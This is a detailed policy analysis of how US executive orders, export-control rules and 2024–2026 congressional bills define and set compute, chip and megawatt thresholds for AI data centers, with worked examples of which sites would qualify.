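| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 100,000 | 67 | 280,000 | 52 | 157 |
| Google Papillion, Nebraska | 80,000 | 84 | 80,000 | 183 | 548 |
| Abilene, Texas | 0 | – | 1,019,000 | 14 | 43 |

With a limit of nine months, Colossus 1 would have qualified in January 2025 and would still qualify now, after its operator nearly tripled its capacity. Papillion would also have qualified in 2025, but whether it qualifies today depends on which training run it is compared with. It could match a run of 10^27 in six months, but a run of 3 × 10^27 would take a year and a half. Papillion was a record-setting site in August 2024, and Epoch AI expects its speed estimates for such sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time. Even if Papillion were 1.3 times as fast as estimated, the larger run would take 14 months, so uncertainty about the frontier matters more here than uncertainty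 about the site.

Abilene had no working AI chips in January 2025, so it would have failed a test based on installed equipment but might have passed one based on construction plans. There is now little need to calculate whether it qualifies, because OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 there, a model it described at release as its smartest yet. Nvidia says a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in GB200 systems, built with OpenAI, has completed several large training runs. Such a cluster is equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s and could perform 10^27 operations in about 58 days.

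A separate estimate provides a rough check on these training times. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 such runs a month at 16-bit precision. At about 2.1 × 10^25 operations per run, that is 4.8 × 10^26 operations a month, almost enough to train Grok 4. The method used here gives 39 days for a Grok 4-sized run on the 370,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI recorded at the site in October 2025. The two results differ by about a quarter, which is much less than the difference made by choosing another time limit.

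The year of comparison matters most for the sites Biden wanted, which were to be operating by the end of 2027. If training compute grew fivefold a year from 10^27 in April 2026, the frontier would reach about 1.5 × 10^28 by then. Completing a training run of that size in 100 days would take 2.1 million H100 equivalents and, with hardware like Abilene's, about 1,700 megawatts of computing equipment. Allowing 8.6 months would reduce this to around 820,000 H100 equivalents and 660 megawatts, and more efficient chips would lower the power further. The White House's description of the sites as "gigawatt-scale" was therefore about right. Very few sites would qualify under the 100-day limit. Epoch AI projects that Google's Goodnight site will reach 2 million H100 equivalents in October 2027, a site in Cedar Rapids 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028.

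### One model trained at several sites

All these calculations assume that a developer trains a model in one place, which may become less common. The computing capacity of the largest data center has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, while frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Longer training runs, whose duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year, have made up part of the difference. Epoch AI's central estimate is that runs will reach the nine-month economic limit around May 2027. To keep training compute growing at the same rate after that, developers will have to build larger clusters faster or spread each run across more clusters.

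Developers usually spread a training run across sites by keeping a copy of the model at each site and giving each copy different training data. After processing a batch, the sites exchange the corrections they have calculated, average them and update every copy before continuing. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per correction, each copy produces 2 terabytes of corrections, which take 16 seconds to send over a link of one terabit per second. Expensive chips may sit idle during that time. Developers can reduce the delay by compressing the corrections, exchanging them less often or continuing to compute while the data travels.

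Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* identifies Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models trained on multiple clusters. But clusters can be close together, and Epoch AI's data center researchers describe training across separate campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below the frontier. Training on multiple clusters is established enough to matter for a legal definition, but it is less clear how far apart the clusters can be at the largest scale.

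Suppose a company links three distant campuses, each with 50,000 H100s, to train a state-of-the-art model that takes 5 × 10^26 operations, under the original 16-bit assumptions. Together, the campuses finish in 96 days. Any one of them would need 289 days, which is over the 8.6-month limit, so no single facility could have trained the model within a reasonable time.

If officials applied the "fixed location" wording in the Federal Register text strictly, none of the three campuses would be a frontier AI data center, and a company could avoid the label by dividing its chips among enough campuses. If they instead treated each campus as "capable of being used to develop" the model because it contributed, a small hall that supplied 1% of the computing would also qualify. Counting the three campuses as one facility fits the engineering best, but it is the reading least consistent with the order's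 wording.

Even for nearby buildings, the amount of compute counted depends on what is treated as one location. Epoch AI groups buildings into one data center if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. It counts Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, which has more than one site, as a single data center with 770,000 H100 equivalents. An official who treated each site as a separate location would get a smaller figure for each.

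Large sites can also contain several clusters. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, the largest known site, with about 1.5 million H100 equivalents. If the three divided that capacity equally, each could perform 10^27 operations in about 30 days. A count of frontier AI data centers would include Colossus 2 only once, even though three developers could each be training a frontier model there.

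## Fixed limits on the speed of computing clusters

Before Biden defined a frontier AI data center, he used a simpler test for computing facilities, a fixed speed threshold. An official can apply it by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, without estimating the frontier, a reasonable training time or utilization.

The test appeared in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. Until the department set its own technical conditions, a cluster was covered if:

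- its machines were physically together in a single data center;
- networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, either directly or through other machines in the cluster;
- it had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

Heim and Koessler treat this as a different kind of threshold from one on training compute because it applies to merely possessing equipment that can train or run models. A site used only for inference would have had to report if its chips and network met the conditions.

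The single-site condition left out distributed clusters. Each of the three linked campuses in the earlier example has 50,000 H100 chips. Even at the H100's faster 8-bit speed, each campus reaches 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, about 1% below the limit, so none of them would have triggered a cluster report.

### From 10^20 per second to 10^26 in total

Section 4.2 also required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The two limits are linked by a simple calculation:

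10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

That time assumes the cluster runs at full speed. At 40% utilization, the run takes 29 days. Training usually takes two to four months, and on that schedule a cluster between a quarter and half as fast could train a reportable model without being reportable itself.

This gap mattered most for cloud computing. Biden wanted US cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Until the Commerce Department defined those models, a model counted only if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the speed and network conditions. A foreign customer could have rented a cluster half as fast and trained the same model in 58 days, and the model would not have counted.

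In 2023, a speed of 10^20 operations per second was well ahead of the frontier. At 40% utilization, a cluster that fast could have repeated GPT-4's training run, about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, in six days. A run of 10^27 operations, the rough guess for Claude Mythos Preview, would take it 289 days, slightly over the 8.6-month economic limit. A cluster at the 2023 threshold might therefore no longer qualify as a frontier AI data center.

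### Undefined precision

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, which Executive Order 14110 did not specify. The table shows how many H100s it takes to reach 10^20 operations per second under three ways of counting.

| Number format | Peak operations per second per H100 | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | 25,300 |

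At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the first cluster draws about 140 megawatts and the last about 35.

The order's wording supports more than one of these answers. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the chip's fastest format, while "for training AI" suggests the format developers train with. That format was commonly 16-bit in 2023 but now appears to be 8-bit for most frontier runs. On the second reading, the number of H100s needed to reach the limit has halved since 2023, even though the text has not changed.

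In January 2025, Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100s. Its speed was just under the limit at 16-bit precision but nearly twice the limit at 8-bit, so its owner could reasonably have argued that the cluster was not covered.

### The 2024 proposed reporting rule

On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning very large models. In September, it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries that support national defense. BIS wanted to know how many US companies had the hardware to develop powerful models that the defense industry might use.

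Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they acquired or developed a covered cluster, or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds at the time.

The proposal kept the figure of 10^20 operations per second but now covered only clusters faster than that. BIS specified that the speed was "without sparsity", which ruled out the last row of the table. It also counted the most common step in AI arithmetic, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, as two operations, in line with industry practice. Counting it as one would have doubled the number of chips needed to reach the limit. But BIS still did not specify 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so the threshold could mean either 101,000 H100s at 16-bit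 or half that at 8-bit.

BIS also raised the network condition to over 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center. The three campuses in the earlier example have a combined speed of about 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so they could have counted as one cluster if their links were fast enough. But the proposed text still referred to "data center networking", and a company might have argued that this term did not cover fiber between cities.

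BIS's follow-up questions had to cover how companies trained their models, who held the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. The list of required topics did not include a cluster's location or total speed, which Biden's order had specifically required. BIS could have asked about these too, since the list was only a minimum.

*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the online AI policy archive AGORA, lists the proposal as not finalized. Trump revoked the 2023 order that required it.

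### "Covered data center" in S. 5616

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues tried to write a similar limit into law in December 2024. Their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), would have required owners of "covered data centers" to report their names and the centers' locations to a new office in the Commerce Department. The senators took most of the definition from Biden's order, without the clarifications BIS had proposed three months earlier.

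| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Single data center | No condition | Physically together |
| Network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 100 Gbit/s, role unclear |
| Peak operations per second | "Of" 10^20 | Greater than 10^20 | "Of" 10^20 |
| Sparsity | Not addressed | Excluded | Not addressed |
| Number format | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |

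A capacity "of" 10^20 literally means exactly 10^20, which almost no data center would have. A court would probably read it as a minimum, since the literal meaning would make the reporting duty nearly useless. But the bill covers models trained with "greater than" 10^26 operations, so a company could argue that the senators knew how to write a minimum and did not write one here.

The network wording is more troublesome. Biden's order required a cluster to have fast networking. The bill covers machines that reach the required speed, "including those connected by data center networking" at over 100 gigabits per second. "Including" normally introduces an example, so the bill could also cover machines without such a network. If fifty companies each rented space in one building for 2,500 H100s and ran them separately, the 125,000 chips would together exceed 10^20 operations per second at either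 precision, but nobody could use them as a single cluster. The bill would arguably still cover them, although the order's definition would not.

The definition ends with "for training covered frontier artificial intelligence models", which could limit the whole definition to machines meant for that purpose or describe only the networked ones. It is also unclear who has to report for the rented building, because the definition covers a set of machines while the reporting duty refers to the owner of a facility. The landlord may not know which chips the tenants have installed.

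Guessing wrong could have been expensive, because S. 5616 provided for fines of up to $1 million a day for violating any of its requirements. The bill would have required the secretary of commerce to recommend any needed changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years, but it had no process for updating the data center limit. It expired about two weeks after its introduction, when the congressional term ended.

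### How export controls measure chips

BIS's export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries, already avoided the precision problem by using total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 whether its 16-bit speed is multiplied by 16 or its 8-bit speed by 8.

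Biden could also have written his cluster limit in TPP. A speed of 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision equals 1.6 billion TPP, which takes 101,000 H100s regardless of the number format used in the calculation.

The first chip controls from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued in October 2022, applied to chips that had both high arithmetic speed and fast links to other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions with slower links, so BIS revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The revision replaced link speed with performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). This made it harder to avoid the controls by combining many small, fast chips. The main threshold in the 2023 rule was 4,800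 TPP, slightly below the 4,992 of Nvidia's older A100.

Export rules can depend on a chip's memory as well as its arithmetic speed. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. To qualify, according to the Compute Law Blog, a chip must be below 21,000 TPP and have memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H100 is under the TPP limit, but a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 systems is far over it, at about 40,000 TPP.

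### Data centers and model weights in the AI Diffusion rule

Measuring chips one at a time does not show how much computing power a buyer is assembling, so the Bureau of Industry and Security also began to approve data centers. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024) created a program for data centers abroad. An approved site could receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment.

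A much broader plan followed on January 15, 2025, the day after Biden signed the order that defined a frontier AI data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion rule, required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for 18 favored countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes how the rule divided the data center program in two. Companies with a "universal" authorization faced limits on where in the world they could place their computing power, while those with a "national" one faced a limit on chips for each country. What a company could build therefore depended on its status, the location and the number of chips, not on whether the site could train a state-of-the-art model.

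The AI Diffusion rule also controlled exports of model weights for the first time. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) describes as adjustable. Sending a covered model's weights abroad could require a license even if no chips left the United States.

Companies were supposed to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the Trump administration was abandoning it. BIS told its staff not to enforce the rule but took another eighteen months to repeal it formally.

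In between, officials tried at least one replacement, a draft that BIS sent for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew on March 13. According to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*, a leaked document discussed making exports of 200,000 or more chips conditional on investment in US data centers or on security guarantees from governments. A former official cited by Reuters thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration (Freifeld, 2026).

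The older chip controls stayed in force throughout. They required a license for buyers in about 40 countries, and for companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement for these companies still applied (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

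### The current limit on remote access

Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted this since November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies that are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The bureau also required licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US companies that meet reporting requirements.

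The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. Those chips would draw roughly a megawatt of power, and just over four racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems would provide the same TPP. Twelve million TPP is less than 1% of the 1.6 billion TPP equivalent to Biden's 2023 cluster limit at 16-bit precision. Running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, 750 H100s would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in a year, slightly less than GPT-4's training compute.

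The new limit applies to the computing that a data center provides to certain customers, whatever the size of the site. The operator of a hall with 800 H100s needs a license to rent them all to a Chinese company, but a campus with a million H100s is unaffected if it has no such customers. Splitting the chips between sites does not avoid the limit, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. The three campuses that fell outside the 2023 order would probably count as one under this test.

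The limit still measures speed, so a Chinese customer renting 7,000 H100s for a week is far over it, while one renting 700 for a year stays under it despite getting about five times as much computing in total.

Suppliers must find out who a data center's customers are and who owns or controls them. If a foreign data center does not provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the restriction can apply even when a non-Chinese direct customer is training a model for a Chinese company. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, is exempt if the parties file a report. Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

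BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion rule at the same time. It removed the control on model weights and the data center authorizations, including the original program from 2024. Export rules therefore no longer use 10^26 operations as a threshold for model weights.

It is unclear whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that existing law was enough. The new rule does not define "remote access." BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the 12 million threshold and on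 how BIS adds up linked sites.

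## Limits based on electricity, equipment and investment

Limits on clusters and chip exports are based on the chips' computing power. Those in Trump's 2025 order and the main data center bills of 2026 are mostly based on electricity. Utilities already need to know how much power a large customer wants, so officials can apply a megawatt test without finding out which chips a site uses. Megawatts are a poor guide to whether a site could train a leading model, but most of these measures have other aims, such as holding down household electricity costs or stopping construction, and each aim calls for a different cutoff.

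### More than 100 megawatts of new load

Executive Order 14318 defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that requires more than 100 megawatts of new load (electricity demand) "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation". Because the list includes inference, a site that only answers chatbot requests can qualify, just as a training site can.

The word "new" excludes power a site already uses. If a company replaced the ordinary servers on a 300-megawatt campus with AI chips and stayed within its existing supply, it would have a very large AI site but add no load. "Dedicated" excludes power used for other work, so a new 150-megawatt campus that reserves 90 megawatts for AI would not meet the threshold. The order is less clear about whether "AI" describes all four uses or only inference. If it describes only inference, a supercomputer for weather simulation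 might count, though the order's stated purpose is to speed up the construction of AI data centers.

The order's benefits go to "Qualifying Projects", and there are four ways to become one:

- the sponsor commits at least $500 million in capital spending;
- the project adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load;
- the project protects national security;
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

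A data center must pass the 100-megawatt test to qualify under any of these alternatives. Each one applies only to "a Data Center Project or Covered Component Project", and a Data Center Project needs more than 100 megawatts by definition. Read literally, the order excludes a 60-megawatt data center even if it costs $2 billion. The $500 million route matters for Covered Component Projects, which include power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that large data centers depend on. A transformer factory that uses 5 megawatts could qualify that way.

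The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) defines Qualifying Projects more loosely than the order does. Its list ends with other data center projects that the secretaries select, which suggests they could choose a smaller site. The order's wording should prevail, but a rival could not sue to enforce it.

Qualifying Projects can receive loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what they produce. Federal aid can trigger an environmental review if an agency has enough control over how the recipient uses it. The order presumes that aid worth less than half a project's cost does not give an agency that control.

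Trump did not explain why he chose 100 megawatts. The figure matches an industry convention: researchers for the Connecticut General Assembly (2025) describe "hyperscale" data centers as those with at least 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet and a power rating over 100 megawatts. A high cutoff suits a permitting program because officials can speed up only a limited number of projects, and the largest are the most likely to need new power lines and power plants. A company whose project falls just below the cutoff can still build it through the ordinary process.

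### Who pays for the grid

A utility may have to build substations, lines or power plants to serve a large new customer. If it spreads the cost across all its customers, households pay part of it. H.R. 9340, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would set a federal standard under which the large customer pays the full extra cost, even if it later cancels its contract. The customer would also have to provide financial guarantees before the utility starts building.

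Representatives Gabe Evans and Kathy Castor introduced the *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) in June 2026. As introduced, it covered any non-residential customer signing a new agreement for facilities with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at one site or campus. In July, a House committee narrowed the bill to facilities that need electricity "primarily to operate information technology infrastructure" and related systems (*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340*, 2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that this removed other large customers, including industrial facilities and manufacturing plants.

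The committee approved the bill unanimously, but the data center industry opposed the change, as Davidson (2026) reported in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*. Technology companies have argued for the same treatment as other large power users, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. Their argument has an engineering basis, since a steelworks and a data center with the same demand can require the same new substation. Lawmakers can reply that data centers are driving much of the growth in demand. CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that US data centers' electricity use could more than double between 2024 and the end of the decade. This reply applies to data centers in general, and the bill has no AI condition.

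The House passed H.R. 9340 by 417 to 3 on September 16, 2026. ConsumerAffairs' *House passes bill aimed at shielding consumers from data center electricity costs* explains that state regulators would have to consider the bill's standard, generally within two years, but could reject it. Senator Martin Heinrich, who wanted a requirement instead, blocked quick passage in the Senate.

Heinrich and three other senators had their own bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). It directs the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity transmission, to make large data centers cover their electricity and grid-upgrade costs. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* gives the cutoff as more than 20 megawatts. World Journal's *資料中心自負電力成本 跨黨派法案國會過關 將送川普簽署* gives it as at least 20, which matters only for a site at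 exactly 20 megawatts.

BAAJA has advanced further than any of the other bills. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House by 249 to 176 on December 1, sending it to Trump, who had endorsed it. Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimates that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). That is roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. The bill also loosens permitting rules for energy projects. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026) calls it a major boost to the AI boom.

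BAAJA's lower cutoff of 20 megawatts makes a large difference where several medium-sized data centers share a utility. Four separate 90-megawatt sites together need 360 megawatts, but each is below the 100-megawatt cutoff in H.R. 9340 and well above BAAJA's. For allocating grid costs, 20 megawatts therefore seems the better cutoff, although the strain from a given load also depends on the local grid's spare capacity.

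### Environmental reports

Representative Don Beyer and Senator Ed Markey introduced matching bills in June 2026, H.R. 9183 and S. 4727, that would require facility operators to report each year to the Environmental Protection Agency. Senator Markey's office (2026) says operators that fail to comply would face fines. The Senate version, the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, would cover facilities with a "maximum rated power capacity or total peak power load" above 50 megawatts that house infrastructure for AI training, inference or "deployment at scale". Both bills went to committee.

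A 50-megawatt site running at 60–80% of capacity uses between 263,000 and 350,000 megawatt-hours a year. That annual total is a better guide to carbon emissions than the site's capacity, but emissions also depend on how the operator gets its power. Operators know a site's capacity before it opens, so a threshold based on capacity lets them tell in advance whether they will have to report.

Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054), introduced on July 21, sets a lower cutoff. It would require every data center with a "power demand" of at least 25 megawatts to report on its electricity, water and backup generators, whether or not it does AI work. Data centers used only by the federal government would be exempt. Operators of new sites would have to file estimates 180 days before opening. Penalties for failing to report could reach $50,000 a day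 for negligence and $100,000 a day for a knowing violation. The bill would also override confidentiality agreements that keep the required information from regulators.

A low threshold suits disclosure requirements because reporting costs an operator much less than upgrading the grid or halting construction. The reports would also show how much electricity and water medium-sized sites use, which would help lawmakers choose later thresholds.

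### A tax test with no minimum size

The tax part of S. 5054 would end bonus depreciation for AI data centers. Bonus depreciation lets a business deduct the cost of equipment at once instead of over several years. This part of the bill uses the test described earlier (at least one GPU and at least 20% of the facility in use for AI) and has no megawatt threshold, so a bank's 1-megawatt data center could lose bonus depreciation. Omitting a threshold makes some sense for a tax deduction, because the deduction applies to each piece of equipment regardless of the building's size.

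The bill exempts any data center with a Gold or Platinum certificate under LEED, a rating system for green buildings, so a 1,000-megawatt campus with a Gold certificate would still get the tax break. Warner defines a GPU as a circuit designed to accelerate image rendering, graphics and parallel computation. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, do not render images, so a site containing only TPUs might not meet the bill's GPU condition and could also keep the tax break.

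In an August white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) on an excise tax for data centers, Senator Ron Wyden would exclude internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments whose companies do not sell AI or cloud services, and small local operators that do not sell to the largest cloud companies. These exclusions would protect a company such as a bank more directly than a test based on the percentage of AI use, though officials would have to examine what each business sells.

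### A ban on construction

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, on March 25, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including work already under way. The ban would last until Congress both expressly ended it and passed laws on matters such as safety reviews of AI products and the sharing of AI's economic gains.

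A site is covered if it develops or operates AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It is also covered if its rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either of two features:

- it can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack;
- it has cooling systems that bring liquid to individual components or submerge the hardware in liquid.

These features are a reasonable way to recognize an AI site from its plans. Ordinary racks draw well under 20 kilowatts, while Nvidia's AI racks draw far more and need liquid cooling. But one powerful rack is enough to meet the condition, so a 30-megawatt cloud site with a single 20-kilowatt rack would count as an AI data center even if it ran no AI.

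A ban has to be harder to avoid than a subsidy program, because builders will look for designs just outside it. The "at scale" wording would cover an AI site built from many 15-kilowatt, air-cooled racks, but it would also leave the owner of a small cluster unsure whether work could continue. The bill sets no fine for breaking the ban, but the energy secretary could inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

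S. 4214, S. 5054, H.R. 9183, S. 4727 and H.R. 9340 will expire in early January 2027 unless they become law first. Democrats will then control both chambers, and The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers* reports that they are likely to introduce a range of new data center bills.

### Three invented sites

Suppose three companies each open a new data center connected to the grid. The megawatt figures are each site's total peak demand, and none of the buildings has a green certificate.

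- The training cluster needs 60 megawatts, cost $2 billion and has liquid-cooled racks of more than 100 kilowatts.
- The inference site needs 150 megawatts and has the same kind of racks, but its operator only runs finished models.
- The cloud site needs 120 megawatts, mostly for websites and storage. It has air-cooled 10-kilowatt racks and uses 5% of its capacity for AI, on GPUs.

| Text and test | Training cluster, 60 MW | Inference site, 150 MW | Cloud site, 120 MW |
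|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14318: over 100 MW of new AI load | No | Yes | No |
| H.R. 9340: at least 100 MW, mainly for IT | No | Yes | Yes |
| BAAJA: over 20 MW | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| H.R. 9183 and S. 4727: over 50 MW, with AI infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| S. 5054, disclosure: at least 25 MW | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S. 5054, tax: one GPU and 20% AI use | Yes | Yes | No |
| S. 4214: AI "at scale", or over 20 MW with AI-type equipment | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

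The training cluster is the only site used to train a model. With hardware as efficient as Abilene's, it could match Grok 4's training run in four to five months, yet it fails both 100-megawatt tests, while the inference site passes every test. Trump's order therefore excludes the training cluster, which would be odd if the order were meant to support frontier research but makes sense if it is meant to help the projects with the largest power needs.

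The two unclear results for the cloud site come from the words "at scale". Five percent of 120 megawatts is 6 megawatts, which can power about 4,300 H100 chips. That is far fewer than a frontier cluster uses, but enough to serve many customers.

### Which megawatts count

S. 5054 does not define "power demand", so whether a site meets Warner's 25-megawatt test can depend on how demand is measured. A site with a rated capacity of 30 megawatts might peak at 26 and average 19. It would meet the test if demand means capacity or peak use, but not if it means average use. The bill adopts an international standard for power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a data center's total energy use to that of its computing equipment, but that standard does not settle which measure applies.

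The annual reports in S. 5054 have a similar problem because operators would report the electricity "contracted for or consumed" each month. If the same site had a contract for 30 megawatts, it could report 21,600 megawatt-hours for a 30-day month based on the contract, or the 13,680 it took from the grid, based on average use. A reader comparing two sites might not know which figure each had chosen. The required peak figure would help, but readers could not use it to work out total consumption.

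H.R. 9340 specifies peak demand, which can't be measured at a site that has not opened. The utility would need to use a forecast or the maximum in the contract, and developers may request more power than they use. Using the contract maximum fits the bill's purpose, because the utility must build for the load it has promised to serve.

Whether a site qualifies under Trump's order can also depend on whether its cooling counts as AI load. If cooling and other overheads add 50% to the computers' power use, the inference site's computers use exactly 100 megawatts, which is not "greater than 100". Counting the cooling is the more natural reading, since the site would not need it without the AI computers, but the order does not specify this.

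Grid tests can miss data centers that generate their own electricity. The Nation's *Voters Just Rejected Data Centers and Big Tech*, an opinion article, argues that BAAJA's cost rules will encourage developers to build private gas plants instead of connecting to the grid. A site fully separate from the grid does not need the public to pay for a substation, so leaving it out of a grid-cost rule is defensible. An environmental rule should include it. The capacity tests in H.R. 9183 and S. 4214 do not depend on a grid connection.

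Representative Suhas Subramanyam has proposed standard energy measurements for data centers in H.R. 9372. The House Science Committee passed the bill by 34 to 1 in June, according to *Rep. Subramanyam's Legislation to Create Data Center Energy Measurement Standards* (2026). Standard measurements would make data centers' energy reports comparable, but Congress would still have to choose which measurement each threshold uses.

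### One building or a campus

An April 2026 draft of the *Ratepayer Protection Act* counted only facilities behind a single point of interconnection, the place where a customer's equipment meets the grid. A developer could have avoided coverage by giving a 150-megawatt campus two connections of 75 megawatts each. Evans and Castor dropped that condition before introducing the bill, but the current wording may leave a similar gap. It adds up the facilities in "a contract or other agreement", so a developer might sign two contracts for 75 megawatts each and argue that neither reaches 100 megawatts.

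S. 5054 uses the 2007 energy law's definition of a data center, which describes a free-standing structure or a facility within a larger one. The operator of five 20-megawatt buildings on one campus could argue that each is a separate data center below the 25-megawatt threshold, even though the campus needs 100 megawatts in total.

Sanders's bill counts sites as one data center if they are next to each other or "otherwise connected" and the same company owns, operates or controls them. It does not define "connected". If a fiber link is enough, a cloud company's data centers across the country could count as one AI data center, and the ban would stop work at even the smallest of them.

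The environmental bill has the same "connected" wording but no ownership condition. Four companies with 15-megawatt AI sites on adjoining plots could together exceed 50 megawatts, and it is unclear which of them would have to report.

### Share of use and more efficient chips

The share of a data center's work that is AI can change faster than the building's power supply. An operator can rent the same chips to an AI company one month and to engineers running simulations the next. Trump's order requires the new load to be "dedicated" to AI but has no rule for what happens if the operator later changes its use. Similarly, under Warner's tax test, a company might deduct the cost of its equipment while AI use is at 15% and pass 20% a year later. S. 5054 does not specify when to measure the share.

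The tests also treat mixed sites differently. A new 180-megawatt data center with 110 megawatts reserved for AI meets Trump's test because its AI load is above 100 megawatts. If only 80 megawatts were reserved for AI, the site would fail that test but still meet H.R. 9340's, which counts all of the site's computing.

More efficient chips weaken any link between megawatts and training ability. Abilene gets over 50% more computing from each megawatt than Amazon's New Carlisle site, so a company could gain that much by replacing its chips, without adding power capacity. Trump's order would not count that upgrade as new load, but Sanders's ban would stop it because the ban covers upgrades as well as construction.

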